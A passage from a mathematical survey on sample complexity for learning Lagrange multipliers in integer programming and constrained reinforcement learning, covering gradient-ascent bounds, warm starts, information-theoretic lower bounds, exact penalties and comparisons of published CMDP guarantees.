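This bound is probably too pessimistic, because it requires the sample average to be accurate throughout the box, while the learner uses only the point where that average is highest. Le and colleagues considered a finer covering argument based on the flat pieces that make up the dual function, but the number of pieces can grow as fast as $2^m$.

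A different argument requires only concavity. *The Sample Complexity of ERMs in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff, 2023) studies convex losses with slope at most 1 on a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. It proves that any exact minimizer of the average loss on the sample has error of order $\varepsilon$ once there are about $d/\varepsilon+1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, up to logarithmic factors. Estimating the loss to within $\varepsilon$ at every point of the ball can take about $d/\varepsilon^2$ samples. The minimizer needs fewer because a bad point has a clearly positive excess loss, and detecting it resembles telling a coin that lands heads with probability $\varepsilon$ from one with probability $2\varepsilon$. That takes about $1/\varepsilon$ tosses, while telling apart two nearly fair coins whose probabilities differ by $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$.

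For the multipliers, the slope times the diameter is of order $m$. Rescaling the result of Carmon and colleagues by this factor suggests an excess risk of order

$$\frac{m^2}{N}+\frac{m}{\sqrt N}.$$

This is a heuristic, not a theorem about multipliers, because the box isn't a ball. If it holds, the $m/\sqrt N$ term dominates once $N$ exceeds $m^2$, and the extra $\sqrt m$ in Le and colleagues' bound comes from the proof, not the method.

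Fitting the whole sample can fail when there are fewer samples than dimensions. In *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Burla and Livni (2026) construct a problem with six times as many dimensions as samples and only one exact fit. With probability at least 1/2, the error of that fit exceeds a fixed constant, however large the sample. Fits that are exact to within about $N^{-1.5}$ also fail. A company with 500 customers and three months of daily data has roughly this ratio of dimensions to samples, but the construction is artificial and doesn't show that fitting fails on routing problems. Stochastic gradient methods can learn this problem because their guarantee depends on the slope and the diameter, and the number of dimensions matters only through them.

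### One pass of gradient ascent

Le and colleagues remove the extra $\sqrt m$ with stochastic gradient ascent, which processes the instances one at a time:

1. Set all multipliers to zero, $\lambda_1=0$.
2. Take the next instance $P_t$ and solve its relaxed problem at the current multipliers $\lambda_t$. Call the solution $x_t$.
3. Compute the shortfall on each coupling constraint, $g_t=b_t-A_tx_t$.
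4. Set $\lambda_{t+1}$ to $\lambda_t+\eta g_t$, then replace any entry below 0 by 0 and any entry above $\lambda_{\max}$ by $\lambda_{\max}$.
5. After $N$ instances, return the average $\bar\lambda=\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^N\lambda_t$.

The step size is $\eta=\lambda_{\max}/(2B\sqrt N)$. Steps 2 to 4 are the standard multiplier update with a cap, except that each update uses a new problem. The whole run solves $N$ relaxed problems, whereas an iterative method that fits the whole sample would usually solve $N$ for each update.

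In the yes-or-no example, with $B=\lambda_{\max}=1$ and $N=400$, the step size is 0.025. When $\lambda$ is below the day's $c$, the relaxed solution is $x=0$, the shortfall is 1/2 and $\lambda$ rises by 0.0125. When $\lambda$ is above $c$, it falls by the same amount. The multiplier therefore rises to 0.2 in the first 16 days. Above 0.2 it falls on three days in five and rises on two, so it stays close to the best shared multiplier.

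The proof follows the distance between $\lambda_t$ and the best shared vector $\lambda^\star$. Clipping to the box can't move a point further from $\lambda^\star$, which is inside the box, so

$$\|\lambda_{t+1}-\lambda^\star\|^2\;\le\;\|\lambda_t-\lambda^\star\|^2+2\eta\,g_t^\top(\lambda_t-\lambda^\star)+\eta^2\|g_t\|^2 .$$

A concave function lies below its tangent planes, so the loss on instance $P_t$ satisfies $u(\lambda^\star,P_t)-u(\lambda_t,P_t)\le g_t^\top(\lambda^\star-\lambda_t)$. Solving the first inequality for the right-hand side of the second gives

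$$u(\lambda^\star,P_t)-u(\lambda_t,P_t)\;\le\;\frac{\|\lambda_t-\lambda^\star\|^2-\|\lambda_{t+1}-\lambda^\star\|^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta}{2}\|g_t\|^2 .$$

The multipliers $\lambda_t$ depend only on earlier instances, and $P_t$ is independent of those, so the expected value of the left-hand side is that of $U(\lambda^\star)-U(\lambda_t)$. When the inequalities for all $N$ instances are added up, the distances cancel except for the first and last. The first squared distance is at most $m\lambda_{\max}^2$, and each $\|g_t\|^2$ is at most $4B^2m$. Dividing by $N$ leaves

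$$\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^N\mathbb{E}\big[U(\lambda^\star)-U(\lambda_t)\big]\;\le\;\frac{m\lambda_{\max}^2}{2\eta N}+2\eta B^2m .$$

Because $U$ is concave, its value at the averaged multipliers is at least the average of its values at $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_N$. The bound therefore holds for $\bar\lambda$ too. With the chosen step size, both terms on the right equal $B\lambda_{\max}m/\sqrt N$, and the excess risk is at most

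$$\frac{2B\lambda_{\max}\,m}{\sqrt N}.$$

The proof does not use a covering argument because it needs only the dual values at $\lambda^\star$ and at the points the algorithm visits. Le and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the order $m/\sqrt N$ in the worst case.

To guarantee an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the algorithm needs $N=(2B\lambda_{\max}m/\varepsilon)^2$ instances. With $B=\lambda_{\max}=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is $400m^2$:

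| Constraints | Instances | Time at one instance a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 13 months |
| 10 | 40,000 | 110 years |
| 100 | 4,000,000 | 11,000 years |

These numbers are enough in the worst case, and an easier distribution may need far fewer. The accuracy requirement also gets stricter down the table, because the allowed error stays at 0.1 while the dual value can vary by up to $2m$ across the box.

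The bound depends on the size of the multipliers as well as their number. The proof uses the box only to bound the distance from zero to $\lambda^\star$, which reaches $\lambda_{\max}\sqrt m$ when every multiplier is at its maximum. Suppose the best multipliers add up to at most $\Lambda$ however many there are, as they do in a CMDP whose Slater margin stays fixed. Then the distance is at most $\Lambda$, and with the step size $\Lambda/(2B\sqrt{mN})$ the same proof gives an excess risk of at most $2B\Lambda\sqrt{m/N}$. For $B=\Lambda=1$ and an error of 0.1, the three sample sizes become 400, 4,000 and 40,000.

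### Learning a starting point

Instead of using the learned multipliers as they are, a solver can start from them and continue to each new instance's own optimum. This is called *warm starting*. For subgradient ascent, which repeats the multiplier update on a single instance, the number of iterations needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best dual value is at most proportional to

$$\frac{L^2\,\|\phi-\lambda^\star(P)\|^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

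where $\phi$ is the starting point and $\lambda^\star(P)$ is the instance's optimal vector. If there are several optimal vectors, Le and colleagues take the shortest. They then look for the $\phi$ with the smallest expected squared distance to $\lambda^\star(P)$.

The point that minimises an expected squared distance is the mean, so the problem reduces to estimating the mean of $\lambda^\star(P)$. The learner solves each training instance and averages the results:

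$$\hat\phi=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\lambda^\star(P_i).$$

Its excess risk is the variance of this average. A number confined to an interval of length $\lambda_{\max}$ has variance at most $\lambda_{\max}^2/4$, so the total over $m$ multipliers is at most

$$\frac{m\lambda_{\max}^2}{4N}.$$

Le and colleagues prove that the order $m/N$ is the best possible here. With $\lambda_{\max}=1$, reaching an excess risk of 0.1 takes 3 instances for one constraint, 25 for ten and 250 for a hundred. They conclude that this is why warm starting often needs fewer samples than learning the final multipliers.

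But 250 and 4,000,000 are answers to different questions, because a squared distance isn't a dual value. For $m=100$ and $B=1$, the Lipschitz constant is 20, so a squared distance of 0.1 allows the dual value to differ by up to $20\times\sqrt{0.1}\approx 6.3$. In general, the root-mean-square distance between $\hat\phi$ and the true mean is at most $\lambda_{\max}\sqrt{m/(4N)}$. Multiplying by $L=2B\sqrt m$ turns this into a bound on the difference in dual value:

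$$2B\sqrt m\cdot\lambda_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{m}{4N}}=\frac{B\lambda_{\max}\,m}{\sqrt N}.$$

This is the same rate as for gradient ascent. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.1 with a hundred constraints again takes a million instances.

The mean also isn't the best shared multiplier. In the yes-or-no example, the mean is 0.44 and gives an expected dual value of 0.076, while the best shared multiplier, 0.2, gives 0.10. Learning from more instances doesn't close this gap.

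Warm starting needs few training instances to save solver iterations. A solver that starts at zero can be a squared distance of up to $m\lambda_{\max}^2$ from the optimal multipliers. Having only $N$ training instances adds an error of at most $1/(4N)$ of that bound, or 1% for 25 instances, regardless of the number of constraints. The remaining distance comes from variation between instances, and more data does not reduce it. In the example, starting at the true mean cuts the expected squared distance from 0.28 to 0.086, and the bound on the number of iterations falls by the same 69%.

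However, learning a warm start takes more computation per training instance. Gradient ascent solves one relaxed problem per instance, while the warm-start learner has to find each instance's optimal multipliers. Demelas and colleagues found that, on a harder set of network design problems, a good solver starting from zero took an average of 208 iterations to find these multipliers to high accuracy. At that rate, a thousand training instances would take about 200,000 iterations. A warm start also requires running a solver on the new instance, whereas multipliers used as final give a bound after solving one relaxed problem.

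How much a good start saves also depends on the solver. Demelas and colleagues used their network's predictions as starting points for two solvers. The *bundle method* remembers slopes from earlier iterations, builds a model of the dual function from them and penalises large moves. The other solver was plain subgradient ascent, with a limit of 100,000 iterations. These are average times on the same harder problems:

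| Solver and tolerance | Start at zero | Start at the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Bundle method, 0.1 | 34.3 s | 16.1 s |
| Bundle method, 0.0001 | 105.0 s | 63.3 s |
| Subgradient ascent, 0.1 | 275.1 s | 271.7 s |
| Subgradient ascent, 0.0001 | 281.0 s | 278.6 s |

Starting from the predicted multipliers halved the bundle method's time at the coarse tolerance but hardly helped subgradient ascent, the solver to which the iteration bound applies. Demelas and colleagues suspect that the step size, which always began at 1, was the reason. The bound assumes a suitably small step, and large early steps can move the multipliers away from a good starting point.

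### Earlier guarantees and later methods

Le and colleagues describe their result as the first rigorous sample guarantee for learning Lagrange multipliers. That is fair for integer programs in general, but Dinitz, Im and colleagues had already proved a guarantee for learned starting points in matching problems, such as assigning workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. Their 2021 paper, *Faster Matchings via Learned Duals*, learns one dual value for each of $n$ workers and jobs, which acts as a multiplier on the rule that everyone gets exactly one match. About $C^2n^3$ instances are enough for a nearly optimal starting point, where $C$ is the largest cost of a single match. Le and colleagues' bound for fitting the whole sample also grows cubically.

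Dinitz and colleagues measure error by the sum of absolute differences between the learned and optimal values, and prove that their solver's running time shrinks as this sum shrinks. A bad prediction can't make the worst-case time longer than that of the standard algorithm. *Learning Predictions for Algorithms with Predictions* (2022) improves their sample bound and adds guarantees for learning online, as the instances arrive.

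When instances fall into distinct groups, several starting points can work better than one. *Algorithms with Prediction Portfolios* (2022) gives the matching solver $k$ sets of dual values and shows that its running time is comparable to what it would be with only the best set, provided $k$ is at most of order $\sqrt n$. Learning $k$ sets doesn't take many more samples than learning one. In the yes-or-no example, one of the two starting points 0.2 and 0.8 would be the exact optimum every day.

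Newer methods also learn how to move from the starting point. *Bundle Network* (Demelas, Frangioni and colleagues, 2025) starts every instance at zero and trains a neural network to choose the direction and length of each step of a bundle method. On the same datasets as the earlier predictor, the learned method usually came closer to the best dual value in a given number of iterations than classical methods with tuned step sizes, although its early iterations took longer to compute. It was trained on runs of 10 iterations but still worked well in runs of 100. Some models trained on assigning items to bins also did well on small network design problems, but none trained on network design worked well enough on assignment.

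*Neural Dual Bounds* (Vyas, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026) applies warm starting to finding the most probable joint value of many linked variables. The relaxation splits the variables into overlapping clusters and uses numbers called messages as multipliers to push neighbouring clusters to agree. A neural network predicts the starting messages, and its output always gives a valid bound, even before training. After the same number of iterations on 15 benchmark models, the bounds from the predicted starts ranged from about as tight as those from a standard start to a million times closer to the optimum.

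Vyas and colleagues also tested problems with two budgets. An outer loop updates one multiplier per budget, and the network supplies starting messages for the inner problem at each update. With further training during the run, this method gave the tightest bounds on grid and image segmentation models. On Bayesian networks, a method with no learning did equally well by reusing the messages from the previous update.

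## What the lower bound on sample cost measures

Gradient ascent learns a shared vector of $m$ multipliers with an error of order $m/\sqrt N$, and Le and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on that order in the worst case. They construct a family of problem distributions that produce nearly identical data but have very different best multipliers. The learner receives $N$ independent instances from one of these distributions and may process them in any way, with unlimited computation. Every algorithm has an expected excess risk of at least a constant times $m/\sqrt N$ on at least one distribution in the family.

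### A family of hard problems

Each instance consists of $m$ separate copies of the yes-or-no problem, in which $x_k$ is 0 or 1, has cost $c_kx_k$ and must be at least 1/2. The dual value is therefore a sum of $m$ terms:

$$u(\lambda,P)=\sum_{k=1}^m\min\Big(\frac{\lambda_k}{2},\;c_k-\frac{\lambda_k}{2}\Big).$$

Only the costs vary between instances. Each $c_k$ is either $\mu$ or $\mu+\sigma$, independently of the others, and both values lie below the cap $\lambda_{\max}$. A hidden bit $v_k$ slightly biases which value occurs, so the higher cost has probability $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ if $v_k=1$ and $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ if $v_k=0$. The earlier example, with a cost of 0.2 on three days in five and 0.8 on the other two, is a single coordinate with $\mu=0.2$, $\sigma=0.6$, $\varepsilon=0.2$ and $v_k=0$.

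The best multiplier for one coordinate is the $\lambda_k$ that maximizes the expected dual value. This value rises with slope 1/2 below $\mu$ and falls with slope 1/2 above $\mu+\sigma$. In between, the dual value rises on expensive days and falls on cheap ones, so the slope of its expectation is half the probability of an expensive day minus half that of a cheap one. This slope is $+\varepsilon/2$ if $v_k=1$ and $-\varepsilon/2$ if $v_k=0$. The best multiplier is therefore $\mu+\sigma$ if $v_k=1$ and $\mu$ if $v_k=0$, a difference of $\sigma$ however small the bias $\varepsilon$ is.

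The slope is never flatter than $\varepsilon/2$, so each unit of error in a multiplier loses at least that much dual value:

$$U(\lambda^\star)-U(\lambda)\;\ge\;\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\sum_{k=1}^m|\lambda_k-\lambda_k^\star| .$$

The average loss is greatest when the bias $\varepsilon$ is about $1/\sqrt N$, because a wrong multiplier is easier to detect when the bias is larger and does less harm when it is smaller. With $N=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the higher cost occurs on 55 days on average if $v_k=1$ and on 45 if $v_k=0$, while chance typically moves the count by about 5. If both values of $v_k$ are equally likely beforehand, the best guess follows the majority of days and is wrong about 16% of the time. With $\sigma=0.6$, a wrong guess loses $0.05\times0.6=0.03$, so the average loss is about 0.0048. With $N=10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the guess is wrong just as often, and the average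 loss is a tenth as large.

### From one constraint to many

Le and colleagues extend this to $m$ coordinates with Fano's method, which turns learning into a test among many hypotheses. They keep at least $2^{m/8}$ of the $2^m$ possible strings of hidden bits, chosen so that any two differ in at least $m/8$ places. The Varshamov–Gilbert lemma guarantees that such a selection exists, and textbooks such as *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) use it for the same purpose. The absolute differences between the best multiplier vectors for any two of these strings then sum to at least $\sigma m/8$. A learner whose vector is within $\sigma m/16$ of the right one by this measure has therefore identified the string.

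The next step limits how much the data can reveal. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions is the average logarithm of how much more likely the data are under the true distribution than under the other one. For one draw of a cost under the two opposite biases, it is

$$\varepsilon\,\ln\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\;\le\;4\varepsilon^2 \qquad\text{for } \varepsilon\le\tfrac12 .$$

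Divergences add up over independent draws, so $N$ instances with $m$ costs each have a divergence of at most $4Nm\varepsilon^2$. If $M$ is the number of strings kept, Fano's inequality gives

$$\Pr(\text{wrong string})\;\ge\;1-\frac{4Nm\varepsilon^2+\ln 2}{\ln M},\qquad \ln M\ge\frac{m}{8}\ln 2 .$$

Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain that $\ln M$ is the uncertainty before seeing the data. Identifying the string reliably requires data that provide nearly that much information. Here the uncertainty and the limit on the information the data can provide both grow in proportion to $m$, so a bias of about $0.1/\sqrt N$ keeps the error probability above 1/2 for any large $m$.

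A learner that picks the wrong string at least half the time is, on average, at least $\sigma m/32$ from the best multipliers. Each unit of distance adds $\varepsilon/2$ to the loss, so the excess risk is at least $\varepsilon\sigma m/64$. Since $\varepsilon$ is of order $1/\sqrt N$ and $\sigma$ can be close to $\lambda_{\max}$, this bound is of order $m/\sqrt N$. Le and colleagues state the theorem for $m\ge16$, but their last step works only for $m>16$, because at $m=16$ the $\ln 2$ term alone lowers the bound on the error probability to 1/2.

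Assouad's method avoids this restriction by adding up $m$ separate two-way tests. *Geometry, Computation, and Optimality in Stochastic Optimization* (2019) describes the method for general optimisation problems. In the hard family, the costs of the other constraints carry no information about $v_k$, so the calculation for one coordinate applies to every coordinate. With 100 instances, every algorithm has an average loss of at least $0.0048m$ over the family, and so at least that much on some member.

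The linear growth in $m$ isn't specific to Lagrangian relaxation. *Information-theoretic lower bounds on the oracle complexity of stochastic convex optimization* (Agarwal, Bartlett and colleagues, 2010) uses biased coins and the same kind of selection to study convex functions on a box in $d$ dimensions. If the slope in each coordinate is bounded, the error after $T$ noisy observations is at least of order $d/\sqrt T$ in the worst case. If only $k$ coordinates of the optimum are non-zero, the lower bound falls to order $k\sqrt{\ln(d/k)/T}$, and a known method achieves it when $k$ is much smaller than $d$. Constraints that don't bind have multipliers of zero, so if only 10 of 1,000 constraints bind, the factor multiplying $1/\sqrt T$ falls from 1,000 to about 21, and the problem may need far less data than the general bound suggests.

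### Error per constraint

Le and colleagues attribute the linear dependence on $m$ to the geometry of Lagrangian relaxation. Their construction also supports a more limited reading, which they don't discuss, in which only the total error grows with $m$ and the error per constraint stays of order $1/\sqrt N$. The dual value in the hard family is a sum of $m$ terms, so the best attainable value grows with $m$ too. With $\mu=0.2$, $\sigma=0.6$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that value averages 0.115 per constraint. The unavoidable loss at 100 instances is 0.0048 per constraint, about 4% of that average for any $m$.

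The number of instances $N$ therefore has to grow as $m^2$, where $m$ is the number of constraints, if the total error must stay below a fixed level, but the same $N$ is enough if the tolerance grows in proportion to $m$. For 100 constraints, allowing an error of 0.1 per constraint instead of 0.1 in total reduces the earlier figure for gradient ascent from four million instances to 400, the same as for a single constraint.

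A proportional tolerance makes sense for a delivery company that grows from 50 customers to 500, because the company also drives further, so an error of 1% of its travel cost is larger in absolute terms. But if a hospital adds seven safety limits to the same robot, neither the robot's possible reward nor the error the hospital can accept grows. The quadratic growth in sample cost would then apply if every multiplier could still be as large as before. A limit on the sum of the multipliers would prevent them from all being that large.

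### An accurate dual value and obedience

The lower bound concerns the dual value. A high dual value speeds up an exact solver but doesn't show whether the relaxed solution satisfies the constraints. Le and colleagues' construction illustrates this, though they don't discuss this point.

In the hard family, the relaxed solution sets $x_k=1$ whenever $\lambda_k>c_k$. A learner that ignores the data and sets every multiplier to $\lambda_{\max}$ gets $x_k=1$ for every constraint in every instance. This satisfies all the constraints, and because $x_k=1$ is the only permitted choice, it is also the cheapest permitted solution. The learner needs no instances at all. For the example with costs of 0.2 and 0.8 and a cap of 1, the results are:

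| Multiplier | Expected dual value | Days on which the relaxed solution satisfies the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | none |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | up to 60%, depending on ties |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 60% to 100%, depending on ties |
| 1.0 | −0.06 | all |

The multiplier that always satisfies the constraint has the worst dual value in the table, −0.06. The expense it bounds from below averages 0.44, so the bound is useless to a solver.

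As with the two-action agent, even exactly optimal multipliers may not identify a solution that satisfies the constraints. Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, study this problem for predictors that must meet requirements such as fairness or safety. In convex problems where the relaxed problem has an optimal solution, at least one such solution at the optimal multipliers satisfies the constraints. When the problem is nonconvex and has a duality gap, optimal multipliers guarantee neither feasibility nor near-optimality. Even without a gap, the learner may return a predictor that violates the constraints, because the dual function determines only an average of the constraint values over several near-optimal predictors, and the learner has to return one of them.

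Rahimi and colleagues measure how far this average can be from what single optimal predictors achieve. The difference is zero if the dual function has no kink at the best multipliers. If some further conditions also hold, the learned predictor comes as close as desired to satisfying the constraints, given enough data. But in the hard family, the dual function has a kink at every best multiplier. At 0.2 in the table, its slope drops from 1/2 to −0.1.

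Guarantees that a learned model obeys its constraints can depend much less strongly on the number of constraints, $m$. *AL-CoLe* (2025) proves one for an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a further penalty for violations. Under the theorem's assumptions, the learned model exceeds each limit by at most that constraint's sampling error. The probability that the guarantee fails is at most $(2m+1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the failure probability allowed for each estimate. If the sampling errors have the common form $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/N}$ for $N$ samples, going from 1 constraint to 100 requires about twice as much data to keep the same accuracy on each constraint and an overall failure probability of 5%. The bound on the error in the objective still grows with the sum of the multipliers. These sample counts can't be compared directly with those of Le and colleagues, because the samples here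 are data points for estimating each constraint, not complete optimisation problems.

### When caution costs reward

Setting every multiplier to its maximum works in the hard family because $x_k=1$ is correct regardless of its cost. But most safety problems involve a trade-off between reward and cost, so a multiplier that is too high makes the agent give up reward that its budget would have allowed.

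Suppose a hospital robot makes $x$ trips a night on average, up to 10. The most urgent parcels go first, so the reward is $10x-x^2/2$. Each trip makes one unit of noise, and the limit is 6 units. With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ on noise, the robot maximises $10x-x^2/2-\lambda x$, so it makes $10-\lambda$ trips.

| Price | Trips | Reward | Within budget | Dual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 45.5 | no | 42.5 |
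| 4 | 6 | 42.0 | yes | 42.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 37.5 | yes | 42.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 18.0 | yes | 50.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.0 | yes | 60.0 |

The best multiplier is 4. Multipliers of 3 and 5 both have a dual error of 0.5, but at 3 the robot exceeds its budget, while at 5 it stays within the budget and loses 4.5 points of reward. The dual error also understates the reward lost to caution. If the multiplier is too high by $e$, the dual error is $e^2/2$, while the reward falls by $4e+e^2/2$. For $e=0.1$, the dual error is 0.005 and the reward falls by 0.405.

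A more accurate multiplier lets the designer use a smaller safety margin. If the designer knows the best multiplier only to within 1, setting it 1 above the estimate guarantees that the robot stays within its budget but can lose 10 points of reward. If the designer knows it to within 0.1, a margin of 0.1 is enough and loses at most 0.82 points. When the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, this tenfold improvement takes a hundred times as much data. The robot stays within its budget in both cases, so the extra data improves only its reward.

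Experiments also show this trade-off. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) uses a multiplier to make a trained policy less likely to choose actions with a high predicted cost, without retraining it. The researchers tried fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 on training tasks in simulated navigation and locomotion. Larger multipliers lowered the return and usually also lowered the share of episodes that went over the cost budget. In each environment, they capped the multiplier at the largest tested value that kept the return above 75% of its level without a multiplier. Always using that maximum could therefore lose up to a quarter of the return on those tasks.

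A different way of charging can avoid the loss from overpricing. The Lagrangian charges for every unit of cost, so a high price discourages even trips that the budget allows. An *exact penalty* charges only for the excess over the budget:

$$J_r(\pi)-\kappa\,\max\{0,\;J_c(\pi)-d\}.$$

*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that, for a concave reward and a convex cost with some slack in the budget, any $\kappa$ above the best multiplier gives exactly the same solutions as the constrained problem. The robot makes 6 trips and earns 42 at both $\kappa=5$ and $\kappa=8$, whereas an ordinary multiplier of 8 would leave it with 18. The designer therefore needs only an upper bound on the best multiplier, which the Slater margin can provide.

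*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version for several constraints that allows $\kappa$ to equal the largest multiplier, which is slightly too permissive. In the earlier example of the robot with two routes, the best multiplier is 1. At $\kappa=1$, always taking the noisy corridor, which violates the constraint, scores $10-3=7$ and ties with the best feasible policy.

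Exact penalties have other drawbacks. *CSPO* (2026) points out that only certain penalties with a sharp corner are exact at a finite $\kappa$. A smooth penalty, such as $\kappa(x-6)^2$, leaves the robot slightly over budget at every finite $\kappa$. At $\kappa=10$, the robot makes 6.19 trips. A large $\kappa$ can also make gradient estimates noisier and deep reinforcement learning agents too cautious.

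The penalty's sharp corner also removes the main advantage of a linear penalty. Whether further cost is penalized depends on the policy's expected total cost, so the penalty can't simply be added to the reward at each step. In vehicle routing, a penalty on the trucks' combined excess would link their routes again, so the problem would no longer split into one small problem per truck.

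## The number of constraints in constrained reinforcement learning

Le and colleagues showed that learning one set of multipliers to a fixed accuracy can require a number of problem instances that grows as $m^2$. In their family of hard problems, each constraint has its own hidden bit, which can be learned only from that constraint's costs. In a single CMDP, by contrast, all $m$ expected costs depend on the same transition probabilities, and most of the theory assumes that the agent has to learn only these because it already knows the cost functions. For example, when a hospital robot learns how often the lift is full, its estimates of energy use, noise and collisions all improve. So there is no obvious reason why ten constraints should require ten times as much data as one.

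### Published guarantees

Many papers study agents that have to explore an unknown CMDP. A smaller group assumes the learner can query a simulator at any state and action, so it does not need to explore. In this setting, Vaswani and colleagues proved near-optimal bounds for one constraint. HasanzadeZonuzy, Kalathil and Shakkottai (2021) allowed $m$ constraints in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Infinite-horizon Discounted Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Bai, Bedi and colleagues did the same in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, as did Buckley and colleagues.

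Newer results change how the agent gets samples or which objective it optimizes. Liu and colleagues study an agent that must gather its own experience in episodes of $H$ steps. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, replace discounted totals with long-run averages per step. Their bounds depend on $h$, which limits how much the starting state can change the total reward or cost beyond the long-run average, and $B$, which limits the expected time before a policy settles into the states it keeps revisiting. Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, assume that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in $k$ known features of the state and action. Their bounds depend on $k$ instead of the number of states, which can be infinite.

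The bounds in the table omit constants and all logarithmic factors except $\log m$. $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\zeta$ is the Slater margin.

| | Data | Constraints | Relaxed feasibility | Strict feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaswani and colleagues | simulator | 1 | $\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$ | $\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$ |
| HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues | simulator | $m$ | $\frac{S^2A\,\log m}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$ | no bound |
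| Bai and colleagues | simulator | $m$ | $\frac{m\,SA}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$ | $\frac{m\,SA}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$ |
| Buckley and colleagues | simulator | $m$ | $\frac{m\,SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$ | $\frac{m^3SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$ |
| Liu and colleagues | episodes | 1 | $\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}$ | $\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$ |
| Wei and colleagues | simulator, average reward | 1 | $\frac{SA(B+h)}{\varepsilon^2}$ | $\frac{SA(B+h)}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$ |
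| Liu, Yang and Vaswani | simulator, linear model | 1 | $\frac{k^2}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$ | $\frac{k^2}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$ |

The bound of HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues grows most slowly with $m$, but it also grows with the square of the number of states, $S$. For a robot with 10,000 states and three constraints, it is more than a thousand times the bound of Buckley and colleagues. Buckley and colleagues point out that people usually design constraints by hand, so $m$ tends to be far smaller than $S$. The guarantee with $\log m$ also holds only for small $\varepsilon$. With 10,000 states and $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon$ can be at most about 0.006, out of a maximum reward of 10.

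The bound of Bai and colleagues grows in proportion to the number of constraints $m$, but it depends on the Slater margin even under relaxed feasibility. Vaswani and colleagues note that it also depends on other properties of the problem, which can be large. The online, average-reward and linear results each cover a single constraint, and Liu and colleagues leave multiple constraints to future research.

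### Where $m$ and $m^3$ come from

The algorithm of Buckley and colleagues draws $N$ next states for every state and action, builds an estimated CMDP from them and runs the multiplier update in it. Each policy it produces is optimal for the estimated CMDP at the current multipliers, so it may look good only because of errors in the estimates. The usual bounds on estimation error don't rule this out, because they apply to policies chosen before sampling.

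The proof extends the one-constraint argument of Vaswani and colleagues:

1. Fix a vector of multipliers in advance, which also fixes the penalised reward. The best policy for this reward in the estimated environment has nearly the same value in the real one, provided that in every state its action beats the runner-up by some gap $\iota$.
2. Add a small random bonus to every reward, which makes an exact tie between two actions very unlikely.
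3. Round each multiplier to a grid with spacing $\varepsilon_1$ between 0 and a cap $U$. The algorithm can then visit only about $(U/\varepsilon_1)^m$ different vectors.
4. Require the gap at all of these vectors at once, because nobody knows beforehand which ones the algorithm will visit. This is a *union bound*, which adds up the failure probabilities. To keep their sum small, the proof has to settle for a gap $\iota$ that shrinks in proportion to the number of vectors.

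The number of samples depends on the gap only through its logarithm:

$$N\;\approx\;\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac1\iota,\qquad \log\frac1\iota\;\approx\;m\,\log\frac{U}{\varepsilon_1}.$$

The number of grid points is exponential in $m$, so its logarithm is proportional to $m$. With the constants in the proof, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, a single multiplier has about 1.5 billion possible values. With three constraints, the grid is finer and has about $10^{29}$ possible vectors. The natural logarithms are 21 and 67, so three constraints need roughly three times as much data as one. Liu and colleagues and Wei and colleagues also round their multiplier to a grid, so directly extending their proofs would probably add a factor of $m$ too.

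For strict feasibility, the algorithm also tightens every budget by an amount $\Delta$ that covers the estimation error. The proof bounds the resulting loss of reward by $2\Delta\sum_i\lambda_i^\star$. Buckley and colleagues then replace the sum by $m$ times their bound on the largest multiplier, which is of order $1/\big((1-\gamma)\zeta\big)$. To keep the loss below a fraction of $\varepsilon$, they set

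$$\Delta=\frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\gamma)\,\zeta}{40\,m}.$$

Estimating the costs to within $\Delta$ takes a number of samples proportional to $1/\Delta^2$, which includes a factor of $m^2$. The grid contributes the third factor of $m$.

Buckley and colleagues suspect that the cubic dependence on $m$ is unnecessary, because Bai and colleagues have a bound that is linear in $m$. They attribute it to the exponential size of the grid, and write that the logarithm of this size is squared later in the proof. But the logarithm appears in the proof only to the first power, and the extra $m^2$ comes from $1/\Delta^2$.

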